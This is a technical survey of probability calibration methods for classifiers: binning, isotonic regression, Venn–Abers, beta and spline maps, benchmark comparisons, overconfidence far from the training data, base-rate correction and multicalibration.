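Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals, or bins, and replaces every score in a bin with the fraction of the bin's calibration cases that are positive. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, give the example of a bin whose cases have an average predicted probability of 0.8, although only 70% are positive. Every new case that falls in this bin gets a score of 0.7.

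The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of cases. Equal widths leave some bins almost empty when a confident classifier puts most of its probabilities near 0 or 1. Equally full bins avoid this but can be far too wide when positives are rare. Suppose 3% of cases are positive and there are ten equally full bins. The top bin holds 10% of the cases, so even if it contains every positive, only 30% of its cases are positive. Binning then can't give any case a probability above 0.3, even if the classifier had correctly given it 0.95.

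Narrower bins preserve more detail but give noisier estimates. If a bin holds equal numbers of messages from two groups, one 70% spam and the other 90%, giving them all 0.8 adds 0.01 to their Brier score. But narrower bins also hold fewer cases. If the true frequency is 0.8, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.04 with 100 cases in the bin and 0.09 with 20. One variant, Bayesian binning into quantiles, averages the results of many sets of bins. Another, scaling-binning, fits a Platt curve and then bins its output.

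Binning is attractive mainly because its error has a provable limit for any classifier. Viti and Holler credit Gupta and Ramdas with guarantees based on Hoeffding's inequality. If a bin holds n independent cases, the chance that its observed frequency differs from the true frequency by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With ten bins of 100 cases each, the chance that all ten frequencies are within 0.163 of their true values is therefore at least 90%. With 1,000 cases per bin, that margin falls to 0.052.

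Viti and Holler extend this to medical images, where a classifier labels every pixel. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so they are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Viti and Holler replace it with a bound that allows for this dependence. Because each image supplies so many pixels, 50 calibration images can be enough for a tight guarantee.

### Isotonic regression

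Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data. It uses the merging procedure behind the CORP diagram to change new probabilities, whereas the diagram uses it to check existing ones. The result is the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Arad and Rosset trace its use as a calibration map to Zadrozny and Elkan, who had also introduced histogram binning.

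Suppose six calibration cases, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each case starts as its own group:

1. The first two groups have frequencies 0 and 0, which is allowed.
2. The third has frequency 1 and the fourth 0. This is a fall, so the two merge into a group with frequency 0.5.
3. The new group lies between a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so nothing else has to merge.

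The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. No other non-decreasing function fits these labels as well. Any non-decreasing function gives the third case some value a and the fourth a value b that is at least as large. The squared error on these two cases is (1 − a)² + b², which is at least (1 − a)² + a², and that is smallest when a is 0.5. Arad and Rosset show that the same step function is the best fit under any other proper scoring rule, so the user doesn't have to choose between the Brier score and log loss when fitting it.

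Isotonic regression causes the most trouble at the ends of the fitted function. If the highest-scoring calibration case is positive, the top step is 1, and every new case with a higher score gets a probability of 100%. If 95% of cases with scores near the top are positive, this happens 95% of the time. A single negative case on that step then makes the log loss infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, in *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity*, warn that users should expect an infinite log loss once the test set is large enough.

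The flat steps also give the same probability to cases that the classifier had ranked. Both faults seem to show in *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, which concerns brain scans that show either a returning tumour or the effects of treatment:

| | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.887 | 0.229 | 0.650 |
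| Platt scaling | 0.887 | 0.132 | 0.407 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.871 | 0.127 | 0.611 |

Isotonic regression has a slightly better Brier score, but with so few patients the difference could easily be due to chance. Its log loss is hardly better than before calibration, which suggests a few confident mistakes.

Centred isotonic regression removes most of the flat steps. It places each group's frequency at the group's average score and joins these points with straight lines. If two neighbouring groups have average scores of 0.3 and 0.6 and frequencies of 0.2 and 0.5, a case that scores 0.4 gets a probability of 0.3. The map can still give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at its ends.

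### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction makes isotonic regression more cautious by including the new case in the fit. Nobody knows the new case's label, so the method fits the step function twice, once as if the label were 0 and once as if it were 1. The two fitted values at the new score, p₀ and p₁, form a pair. Here are the pairs for three new cases, using the same six calibration cases:

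| Position of the new score | p₀ | p₁ | Merged probability | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below all six | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between the third and fourth | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above all six | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

For the highest score, the labels with an extra 0 are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The last 1 and the new 0 merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5. This is lower than the 1 before them, so that case joins the group and the group's frequency becomes 2/3.

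Users who need a single number usually take p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Vovk and colleagues derive this by measuring the extra log loss from using the merged probability p instead of the member of the pair that matches the true label. The extra loss is log(p₁/p) if the label is 1 and log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if it is 0. The formula makes the two equal, which minimizes the larger one. With N₊ positive calibration cases, p never exceeds (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2), so the log loss stays finite. This bound is also Platt's softened target for a positive case.

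The guarantee applies to p₀ and p₁ as a pair. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population. If we take p₁ for each new case whose true label is 1 and p₀ for each whose true label is 0, the chosen numbers are perfectly calibrated, whatever the classifier and however small the calibration set.

A classifier that gives every message the same score shows why. If 40 of 99 calibration messages are spam, the pair is 40/100, which counts the new message as not spam, and 41/100, which counts it as spam. The number that matches the new message's true label is the share of spam among all 100 messages. The new message is equally likely to be any of the 100, so this share is exactly its chance of being spam.

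But choosing the right member of the pair requires the label, which is what the user wanted to predict. Vovk and colleagues state that the merged probability has no such guarantee. The pair is not a confidence interval either, although Manokhin and Grønhaug describe it as guaranteed to contain the true probability. In this example the pair is only 0.01 wide, while the observed share of spam varies by about 0.05 by chance, so the true share usually lies outside the pair. The conditional probability η(x) that a particular message is spam could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

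The merged Venn–Abers probabilities do well in practice. Vovk and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from a census data set and calibrated them on another 1,000. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six. Venn–Abers had a lower log loss than Platt scaling and a lower Brier score than isotonic regression for every classifier, though some of those differences were tiny. For five of the classifiers, the researchers fitted Platt's curve to probabilities instead of log-odds, which puts it at a disadvantage. The sixth was a support vector machine with ordinary scores, and Venn–Abers still had a lower log loss than Platt scaling.

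### Beta calibration, quadratic scaling and splines

Some maps keep a formula but allow more shapes. Beta calibration takes a classifier's probability p and computes

σ(a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c)

If a = b, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the probabilities within each class follow beta distributions, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1.

The third parameter lets the map adjust the two ends of the scale differently. Near 0, log(1 − p) is almost zero and a controls the result, while near 1, log p is almost zero and b controls it. With a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 1.04, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, 0.1 becomes 0.03 and 0.9 becomes 0.88. A Platt curve on the log-odds that kept 0.5 fixed would have to move 0.1 and 0.9 both away from 0.5 or both towards it. Beta calibration can still produce only certain shapes of curve, and Silva Filho and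 colleagues suggest a map without a fixed formula for a classifier whose errors are severe and complicated.

Quadratic scaling also has three parameters. It adds a squared term to Platt scaling on the log-odds. Platt rejected this term because it can bend the curve downwards.

Spline calibration draws a smooth curve from cubic pieces. The fit minimises the loss on the calibration set plus a penalty on the curve's total bending, so a strong penalty gives almost a straight line and a weak one lets the curve follow the noise. A variant fits the spline to a running total of the positives, counted in order of score, and uses its slope as the probability. The running total is much less noisy than the frequencies. If the next 10% of cases add positives amounting to 7% of all cases, the slope there is 0.7.

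### How much data flexibility needs

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested how the amount of calibration data affects Platt scaling and isotonic regression, the more flexible of the two. They calibrated nine of their ten learning methods with each, using calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases. They repeated each trial ten times on each of eight problems and averaged the squared error.

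Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine methods when there were few calibration cases. Its advantage disappeared somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases, depending on the method. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression always did at least as well as Platt scaling.

How much either map helped depended on the classifier:

- Boosted trees, boosted stumps and support vector machines improved even with small calibration sets. Above 1,000 cases the two maps were practically indistinguishable.
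- Naive Bayes improved at almost every size, and isotonic regression pulled ahead as the data grew, because a logistic curve on probabilities cannot follow an inverted S.
- Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression were well calibrated already. Neither map helped them much even with 8,192 cases, and both did harm when the calibration set was small.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana noticed that the fitted curves pulled the most extreme probabilities of well-calibrated classifiers away from 0 and 1. A curve that took the log-odds as input would have avoided this, so some of isotonic regression's advantage with plentiful data may come from the choice of input for the curves rather than from its own flexibility.

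The recent paper *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* used 1,638 calibration cases and found that Platt scaling often made calibration worse while isotonic regression improved it. For one boosted-tree model, Platt scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0145 to 0.0238, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.0123. This pattern fits the learning curves. However, a 0.002 reduction in ECE is too small to mean much on 2,808 test cases, and ECE tends to favour step functions.

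### CalArena: nearly 2,000 experiments

The broadest comparison so far is *CalArena*, which Berta and colleagues published in May 2026. Each of its nearly 2,000 experiments takes one trained classifier and one data set, fits every map to the classifier's predictions on held-out cases, and tests the results on other cases. The binary experiments fall into three groups:

- 832 experiments use classical models for tabular data, such as random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, on 104 data sets.
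- 314 use newer tabular models, including networks that come already trained on many other tables, on 30 data sets.
- 13 use image networks on three data sets. Five of the 13 turn a ten-class problem into a choice between animals and machines.

Berta and colleagues evaluate a map by how much it lowers the average loss, usually the Brier score. If the loss falls, the map reduced calibration error by more than it worsened refinement.

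ECE is a poor basis for ranking maps because it favors binning. A map with ten bins has at most ten different outputs, each matching the observed frequency in its own part of the calibration set. Little miscalibration therefore remains for ECE to measure on new cases, and ECE ignores the differences between cases that binning erased. On the classical tabular models, histogram binning with bins holding equal numbers of cases ranked first of 20 entries on ECE and last on the Brier score.

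The table shows the average improvement in Brier score for a selection of maps, multiplied by 100:

| Map | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Spline | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
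| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Binning, equal widths | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Binning, equally full | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

The tabular averages are uncertain by about 0.4 to 0.5 on this scale, because a few badly calibrated cases affect them heavily. Berta and colleagues therefore rank the maps by win rate, the share of the other entries that a map beats in a typical experiment. The unmodified classifier counts as an entry.

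On the classical tabular models, no map helped consistently: the best win rate was only about 0.6, and leaving scores unchanged achieved about 0.5. On the newer tabular models, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and the spline all exceeded 0.7, while leaving scores unchanged fell below 0.5. These gains were more consistent but still small. On images, Platt scaling on log-odds exceeded 0.8, and leaving scores unchanged fell below 0.2. Averaged over the three groups, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration ranked highest, with the spline fourth.

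The three best maps all apply a logistic function to simple combinations of log-probabilities. Platt scaling did much worse in every group when its inputs were probabilities, which supports the suspicion about the older comparisons. The spline did well, which shows that a flexible map can be competitive if it is kept smooth. General-purpose learning methods used as maps mostly did worse than maps designed for calibration. One of these, the boosted-tree method CatBoost, improved when Berta and colleagues made its trees shallower and prevented it from reversing the order of the scores.

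The maps differ more in log loss. On the classical tabular models, isotonic regression raised it by 0.16 on average, while Venn–Abers lowered it by 0.016 and quadratic scaling by 0.013. Centred isotonic regression did as badly as the ordinary kind, so the increase must come mainly from the probabilities at the ends, not the flat steps.

Every map in the benchmark ran with fixed settings, such as ten bins, which may have worsened some of their results. The image group is small, and the benchmark includes no language models.

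### A different winner in January

Four months earlier, Manokhin and Grønhaug had reached a different ranking on 30 binary data sets from the same collection that supplied CalArena's newer tabular models. They found Venn–Abers best on average and called Platt scaling "much of a coin toss". The table sets their changes in log loss beside CalArena's for the newer tabular models:

| Map | January: average change in log loss | January: how often log loss improved | CalArena: average change in log loss |
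|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −0.013 |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −0.014 |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | −0.007 on probabilities, −0.014 on log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | Slight rise | Not given | +0.029 |

The fifth map, Pearsonify, builds intervals around probabilities and takes a single number from them. It raised log loss markedly.

If the January study fitted Platt's curve to probabilities, the two rankings differ only in the order of Venn–Abers and beta calibration, which are nearly tied in both. Manokhin and Grønhaug apply the curve to the "uncalibrated score" and refer to scikit-learn's implementation, which Berta and colleagues used for their version on probabilities.

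The choice of models also affects the results. Manokhin and Grønhaug didn't tune their classifiers, which included naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, while Berta and colleagues chose strong models and tuned their settings. An untuned nearest-neighbour classifier sometimes gives the true label a probability of zero, and a map that removes such zeros cuts the log loss by a huge percentage. Averaging percentage changes therefore favours maps such as Venn–Abers, whose merged probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1.

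The calibrated classifiers in the January study were trained on less data than the uncalibrated ones. This makes every map look less helpful, but it can't explain the differences between maps. It may help explain why three of the strongest models, TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine, ranked better without any map. Venn–Abers more than doubled the computing time for predictions on average.

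### Choosing a map for the data at hand

Classical statistics offers a rough guide to what flexibility costs. If a map has the right shape and the user fits k numbers to n cases, errors in those numbers add about k/(2n) to the log loss on new cases:

| Map | Numbers fitted | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
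| Beta or quadratic | 3 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| Ten bins | 10 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The best maps in CalArena lowered log loss on tabular data by roughly 0.015. So with 100 cases, estimation error in a map with two or three parameters can add about as much log loss as the map removes, unless the classifier is badly calibrated.

With fewer than a few hundred cases, Platt scaling with softened targets is the sensible choice for support vector machines and boosted trees, whose scores are distorted enough to justify it. For neural networks, temperature scaling is simpler still because it fits only one parameter. If a tabular model shows no sign of miscalibration, its scores should probably be left unchanged.

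Platt scaling on log-odds remains a good default for several hundred to a few thousand cases, and beta calibration takes little more work. Quadratic scaling does equally well on average, but the user should check that its curve doesn't turn downwards in the range of scores where there are cases.

A spline or Venn–Abers is worth trying once there are many thousands of cases, especially if a reliability diagram shows a plateau or another shape that no simple formula can fit. Ordinary isotonic regression is acceptable if nobody will treat its zeros and ones as certainties. Histogram binning makes sense mainly when someone needs a provable limit on the error of each stated probability. With ten bins, a limit of about 0.05 requires roughly 10,000 cases.

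These sizes assume that both classes are reasonably common. A calibration set of 1,000 transactions with 3% fraud contains only 30 frauds, so a flexible map has very little data to fit at the high scores where decisions are made. It is then safer to choose a map as if the set were much smaller, and to compare it with the unmapped scores on further held-out cases, using a proper scoring rule.

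## Where a repaired score still misleads

A calibration map that passes every check on held-out cases can still fail on an input unlike any of them, or in a population where positives are much rarer. Even on familiar data, a probability can be correct on average across the cases that share a score but wrong for each one.

### Inputs far from the data

Suppose someone sends the toy mail filter a message containing "winner" 10 times and "free" 30 times, ten times the counts in message A. The score is 49, and the logistic function gives the message a chance of about 5 in 10²² of being legitimate. The filter's training mail may have contained nothing like it. The message is very far from both the boundary and the training data, but the score depends only on its distance from the boundary.

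Many neural networks behave in the same way. Their basic operation, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it computes max(0, t). Here is a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls and reaches 0 again at x = 2. Suppose all the training data lie between 0 and 2. The score keeps falling at the same rate beyond x = 2, so it is −8 at x = 10 and −98 at x = 100, where the network assigns the negative label a probability of almost 1.

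Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction. Their argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within a region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
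2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a straight ray. A ray that leaves a convex region can't come back to it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the gap between two class scores has the form α·c + d. Unless c is zero, the gap grows without limit, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition for a trained network.

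A temperature can't solve the problem. Dividing the scores by T changes c to c/T, so an input has to be roughly T times as far away to get the same confidence. In the tiny network, T = 2 changes −98 to −49. Binning would cap the probability at the frequency in the top bin, but it would still put the strange input among the most certain cases, so a system that refers doubtful cases to a person would not refer this one. Using the gap between the top two scores, as Liang and colleagues propose, doesn't help either, because that gap grows as the input gets farther away.

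Classifiers that compute scores from similarities to training cases can avoid the problem. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity at distance r is exp(−γr²), which soon becomes negligible as r grows. Hein and colleagues prove that all K classes therefore get probabilities close to 1/K far from every training case. For example, with two classes, γ = 1 and coefficients that differ by no more than 10 in total, their formula gives any input more than 2.5 units from every training case a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. A support vector machine usually adds a constant b, so its score approaches b instead of zero.

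### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the confidence through training. One method adds noise images to the training data and penalises high confidence in any class on them. A stronger version first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then penalises the result. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

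| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so every label the classifier assigns is wrong, and its average confidence of 0.80 equals its calibration error. Both methods substantially reduced that confidence without increasing the error rate on CIFAR-10. Neither helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are structured much like those in CIFAR-10.

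The theorem still applies to the retrained networks. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by larger and larger numbers until the confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after training with altered noise. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 in both cases.

Real images can't grow like this because their pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. But when the researchers limited the enlarged images' pixel values to that range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. The network trained with altered noise was that confident on 3.4%.

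In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) instead added an extra class to the network's output for inputs that belong to none of the others. The ordinary class scores are linear in the outputs of the network's last internal layer, while the extra class's score uses the squares of those outputs, with positive weights. Suppose an ordinary score is 3t at distance t and the extra class's score is 0.1t². The ordinary score is higher at t = 10 (30 against 10) but lower at t = 100 (300 against 1,000). Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the highest score in almost every direction.

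They tested this on noise images enlarged 10,000 times, with a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. Standard networks accepted at least 99% of the enlarged noise on all five data sets, and the new networks accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 51% and the new one 6%. An extra class with an ordinary linear score did as well on the realistic images, so the squares matter only far from the data.

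Training an extra class for unfamiliar cases requires examples of what the classifier should not recognise. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images from elsewhere. Liang and colleagues say that choosing a typical detector's cut-off similarly requires a set of familiar cases and a set of unfamiliar ones. They also point out that even a perfect detector would accept the familiar cases that the classifier gets wrong.

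The theorem does not apply to some newer designs, even without an extra class. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded. But a bounded score can still be far too large, since a score of 20 already corresponds to an error probability of two in a billion.

### When the base rate changes

A score can also mislead about inputs that look entirely familiar, because positives are rarer where the classifier is in use than they were in the calibration set. Fortunately, a simple correction may be enough, as it was for the filter trained on mail that was half spam. By the form of Bayes' rule behind Platt's curve, the odds that a case is positive are π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate, times the ratio of the two classes' densities at its score. Suppose the base rate changes to π′ while the two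 densities stay the same. If we take logarithms and subtract the old log-odds from the new, the densities cancel:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

Suppose a hospital calibrates a test on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, then uses it to screen a population in which 1% are ill. A patient gets a calibrated probability of 0.90, which is log-odds of log 9, or 2.20. The log-odds of the base rate have fallen from zero to log(1/99), or −4.60. Adding this change to the patient's log-odds gives a corrected value of −2.40, which is a probability of 0.083.

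If 9% of ill people and 1% of healthy people get this score, then in a group with equal numbers of each, nine in ten people with the score are ill. Among 10,000 people in the screening programme, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. 9 of the ill and 99 of the healthy get the score, so the probability that someone with the score is ill is 9/108, or 0.083. For the corrected probability to be 0.90, the original would have to be about 0.999.

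Like Elkan's formula, the correction assumes that ill people get the same distribution of scores in both settings, and that healthy people do too. This assumption can easily fail in medicine, because screening finds disease at an earlier stage. If only 3% of ill people in the screening programme get the score, the true probability is 3/102, or 0.029, so the corrected figure of 0.083 is almost three times too high.

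The hospital also needs the new base rate, which it can estimate without new labels under the same assumption. Suppose the test flags 80% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. In a population with base rate π′, it then flags a share of 0.05 + 0.75π′, so if it flags 5.75%, the base rate is 1%. When disease is rare, though, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the test really flags 5.5% of healthy people, the same 5.75% implies a base rate of only 0.3%.

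### When more than the base rate changes

No such formula exists when photographs become blurred or spammers change their vocabulary. Rashid and colleagues measured calibration on rotated handwritten digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. As the corruption grew more severe, the standard network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose more than any alternative's. A version of their extra-class method had the lowest ECE for digits rotated by more than 30 degrees. Networks trained to spread their probability evenly over the classes for unfamiliar images did best on the corrupted photographs.

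A correction can do harm when the population changes. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to correct the probabilities of 120 classifiers in production at Meta. The median change in ECE was a 54% decrease, but for the worst tenth of the classifiers ECE rose by at least 7.6%. In a second round with 65 classifiers, it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. In a sample of the classifiers that got worse, most of the failures came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. The method checks its corrections on held-out cases before accepting them, but those cases came from the training population, so the check could not detect the problem.

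If true labels arrive after deployment, the user can keep refitting the map. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) combines Platt scaling with online logistic regression, which updates the map as labels come in. In the simplest version of such an update, the map is p = σ(a·s + b), where s is the classifier's log-odds. After each case with true label y (0 or 1), the user adds a small multiple of y − p to b and the same multiple of s·(y − p) to a. If a message with a probability of 0.9 turns out to be legitimate, y − p is −0.9, and the next similar message gets a slightly lower probability.

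Even the best Platt curve may have the wrong shape and remain miscalibrated, so Gupta and Ramdas add a second correction, called calibeating. They contrast their method with algorithms that ignore the inputs and achieve calibration on drifting data by predicting roughly the running average of past labels. Those predictions hardly distinguish one case from another. A mail filter can often get the labels it needs for these corrections from users who report spam, but a bank learns only years later which loans went bad, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

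### One score for different kinds of case

Suppose a filter gives a spam probability of 0.8 to a group of messages. Half of them mention a lottery, and 60% of those are spam. The other half link to a known fraud, and all of those are spam. Overall, 80% of the messages are spam, so the filter is perfectly calibrated, but its probability is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

The error can lead to bad decisions. If losing a legitimate message is three times as bad as reading a spam message, the threshold is 0.75 and the filter blocks both kinds. If reading a spam message counts as 1 unit of harm, blocking a lottery message does 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units of harm on average, while delivering it would do 0.6.

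*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the resulting loss the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the refinement error described earlier, which is the average squared gap between η(x) and the frequency of positives among cases with the same score. In the example, it is 0.2², or 0.04. The total Brier score is 0.16, and the remaining 0.12 is noise that no classifier could remove.

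No calibration map can reduce the grouping loss, because it is refinement error. A map can also stop being calibrated if the mix of messages that share a score changes. If nine in ten messages with this score mention a lottery, only 64% of all messages with this score are spam, even though neither kind of message has changed.

### Measuring what the score leaves out

The grouping loss depends on η(x), which nobody observes, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate part of the loss. They divide cases with similar scores into regions and compare the frequency of positives in each. This measures the variation in true probabilities between regions but not the variation within them, so it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss.

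To find useful regions, they bin the scores and, within each bin, train a decision tree on half of the cases. The tree uses the numbers from the network's last internal layer to separate cases by label. They then calculate the frequencies on the other half.

The estimate needs two corrections. Frequencies differ between regions by chance, even when the true probabilities are the same. For two regions of ten cases each and a true probability of 0.8 everywhere, chance alone gives an average apparent loss of 0.008, a fifth of the loss in the mail example. Binning also adds to the apparent loss, because it groups cases with different scores. If a calibrated classifier's scores are spread evenly over a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, this adds about 0.0008. The researchers subtract an estimate of both effects.

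If the tree splits messages by length when the difference is whether they mention a lottery, both regions may have a frequency of 0.8, and the estimate will be close to zero. So although a high estimate is good evidence that a classifier gives unlike cases the same score, a low one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. Most had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of ImageNet classes. After isotonic regression, one of them, a small ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. The groups seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the kind of depiction. A large Vision Transformer with slightly higher accuracy had a smaller grouping loss.

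Artificially corrupted photographs gave similar results, but the researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The contrast was the same for a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. It showed no sign of grouping loss on the five topics in its training data but did on five new topics, both before and after recalibration. A single map may therefore be enough for these networks on familiar data. When the data change, the same score can cover cases with quite different error rates, and refitting the map corrects only their average.

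### Calibration within many groups

Someone who knows which kinds of case might differ can require the classifier to be calibrated within each kind. A classifier is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its probabilities match the observed frequencies within every group. The groups may overlap, so a medical classifier might have to be calibrated for women, for people over 60 and for women over 60.

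Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, measure the failure as the largest absolute value of

E[c(x)·w(p(x))·(y − p(x))]

over all the groups and score ranges under consideration. In the simplest case, c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and w(p(x)) does the same for a range of probabilities. In the mail example, the lottery messages contribute ½ × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.1 and the fraud messages +0.1. Without c, the two cancel. The measure also depends on the size of the group. An error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 1% of all cases contributes only 0.002, so someone who wants to protect small groups should look at the error within each group as well.

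Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 in research on fairness. Their algorithm searches for a group and a score range in which the probabilities are wrong, shifts those probabilities towards the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no large error. In the mail example, 0.8 changes to 0.6 for the lottery messages and to 1 for the others. Each change lowers the Brier score by 0.02, and together they remove the entire grouping loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the procedure never raises the expected squared error of the classifier it starts from, though it makes the classifier more complex.

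That guarantee depends on having enough data to tell real errors from accidental ones. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that standard algorithms need a number of cases that grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. More complicated methods achieve the best possible rate, about 1/ε³. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about 16 times as many cases with a standard algorithm and about 8 times as many with the best one.

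Multicalibration also protects only the groups it is applied to. Hansen, Devic and colleagues point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect classifier fails, such as all the cases it labels wrongly. Requiring calibration for that group could amount to requiring a perfect classifier. In practice, people choose groups using features they can record and care about.

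### Does it beat simple scaling?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 groups for each data set. They compared the results with uncorrected classifiers and with ordinary calibration maps fitted without regard to groups. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE for the group with the largest error:

| Data and classifier | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson's algorithm |
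|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

For neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration gave no statistically significant improvement. It helped naive Bayes and support vector machines, but isotonic regression often helped about as much. On images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in some by half or more, but isotonic regression did better on the online comments.

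The result for naive Bayes on medical visits looks less impressive when compared with the results for other classifiers. The multicalibration algorithm had an error of 0.104 and an accuracy of 83.5% for all six kinds of classifier on that data set, which suggests that the selected settings gave it all the training data and left none for the classifier. Labelling every case negative would be right about 83% of the time. The uncorrected neural network was right 86.4% of the time and had a smaller error in its worst group.

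In theory, an ordinary network may need little correction. If a simple function of the inputs could identify a group whose predicted probabilities are wrong, a larger network could include that function and lower its training loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this argument, but Hansen and colleagues caution that such proofs assume an idealised form of training.

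In 2026, Futami and Ishida also found simple scaling hard to beat. They compared Platt scaling, temperature scaling and a multicalibration algorithm on photographs of faces and on online comments. Platt scaling was strong, especially on ECE, and the multicalibration algorithm was competitive on errors within groups. Temperature scaling was less reliable in some experiments with faces. The researchers suggest that using one temperature for everyone may not be enough to correct errors in subgroups.

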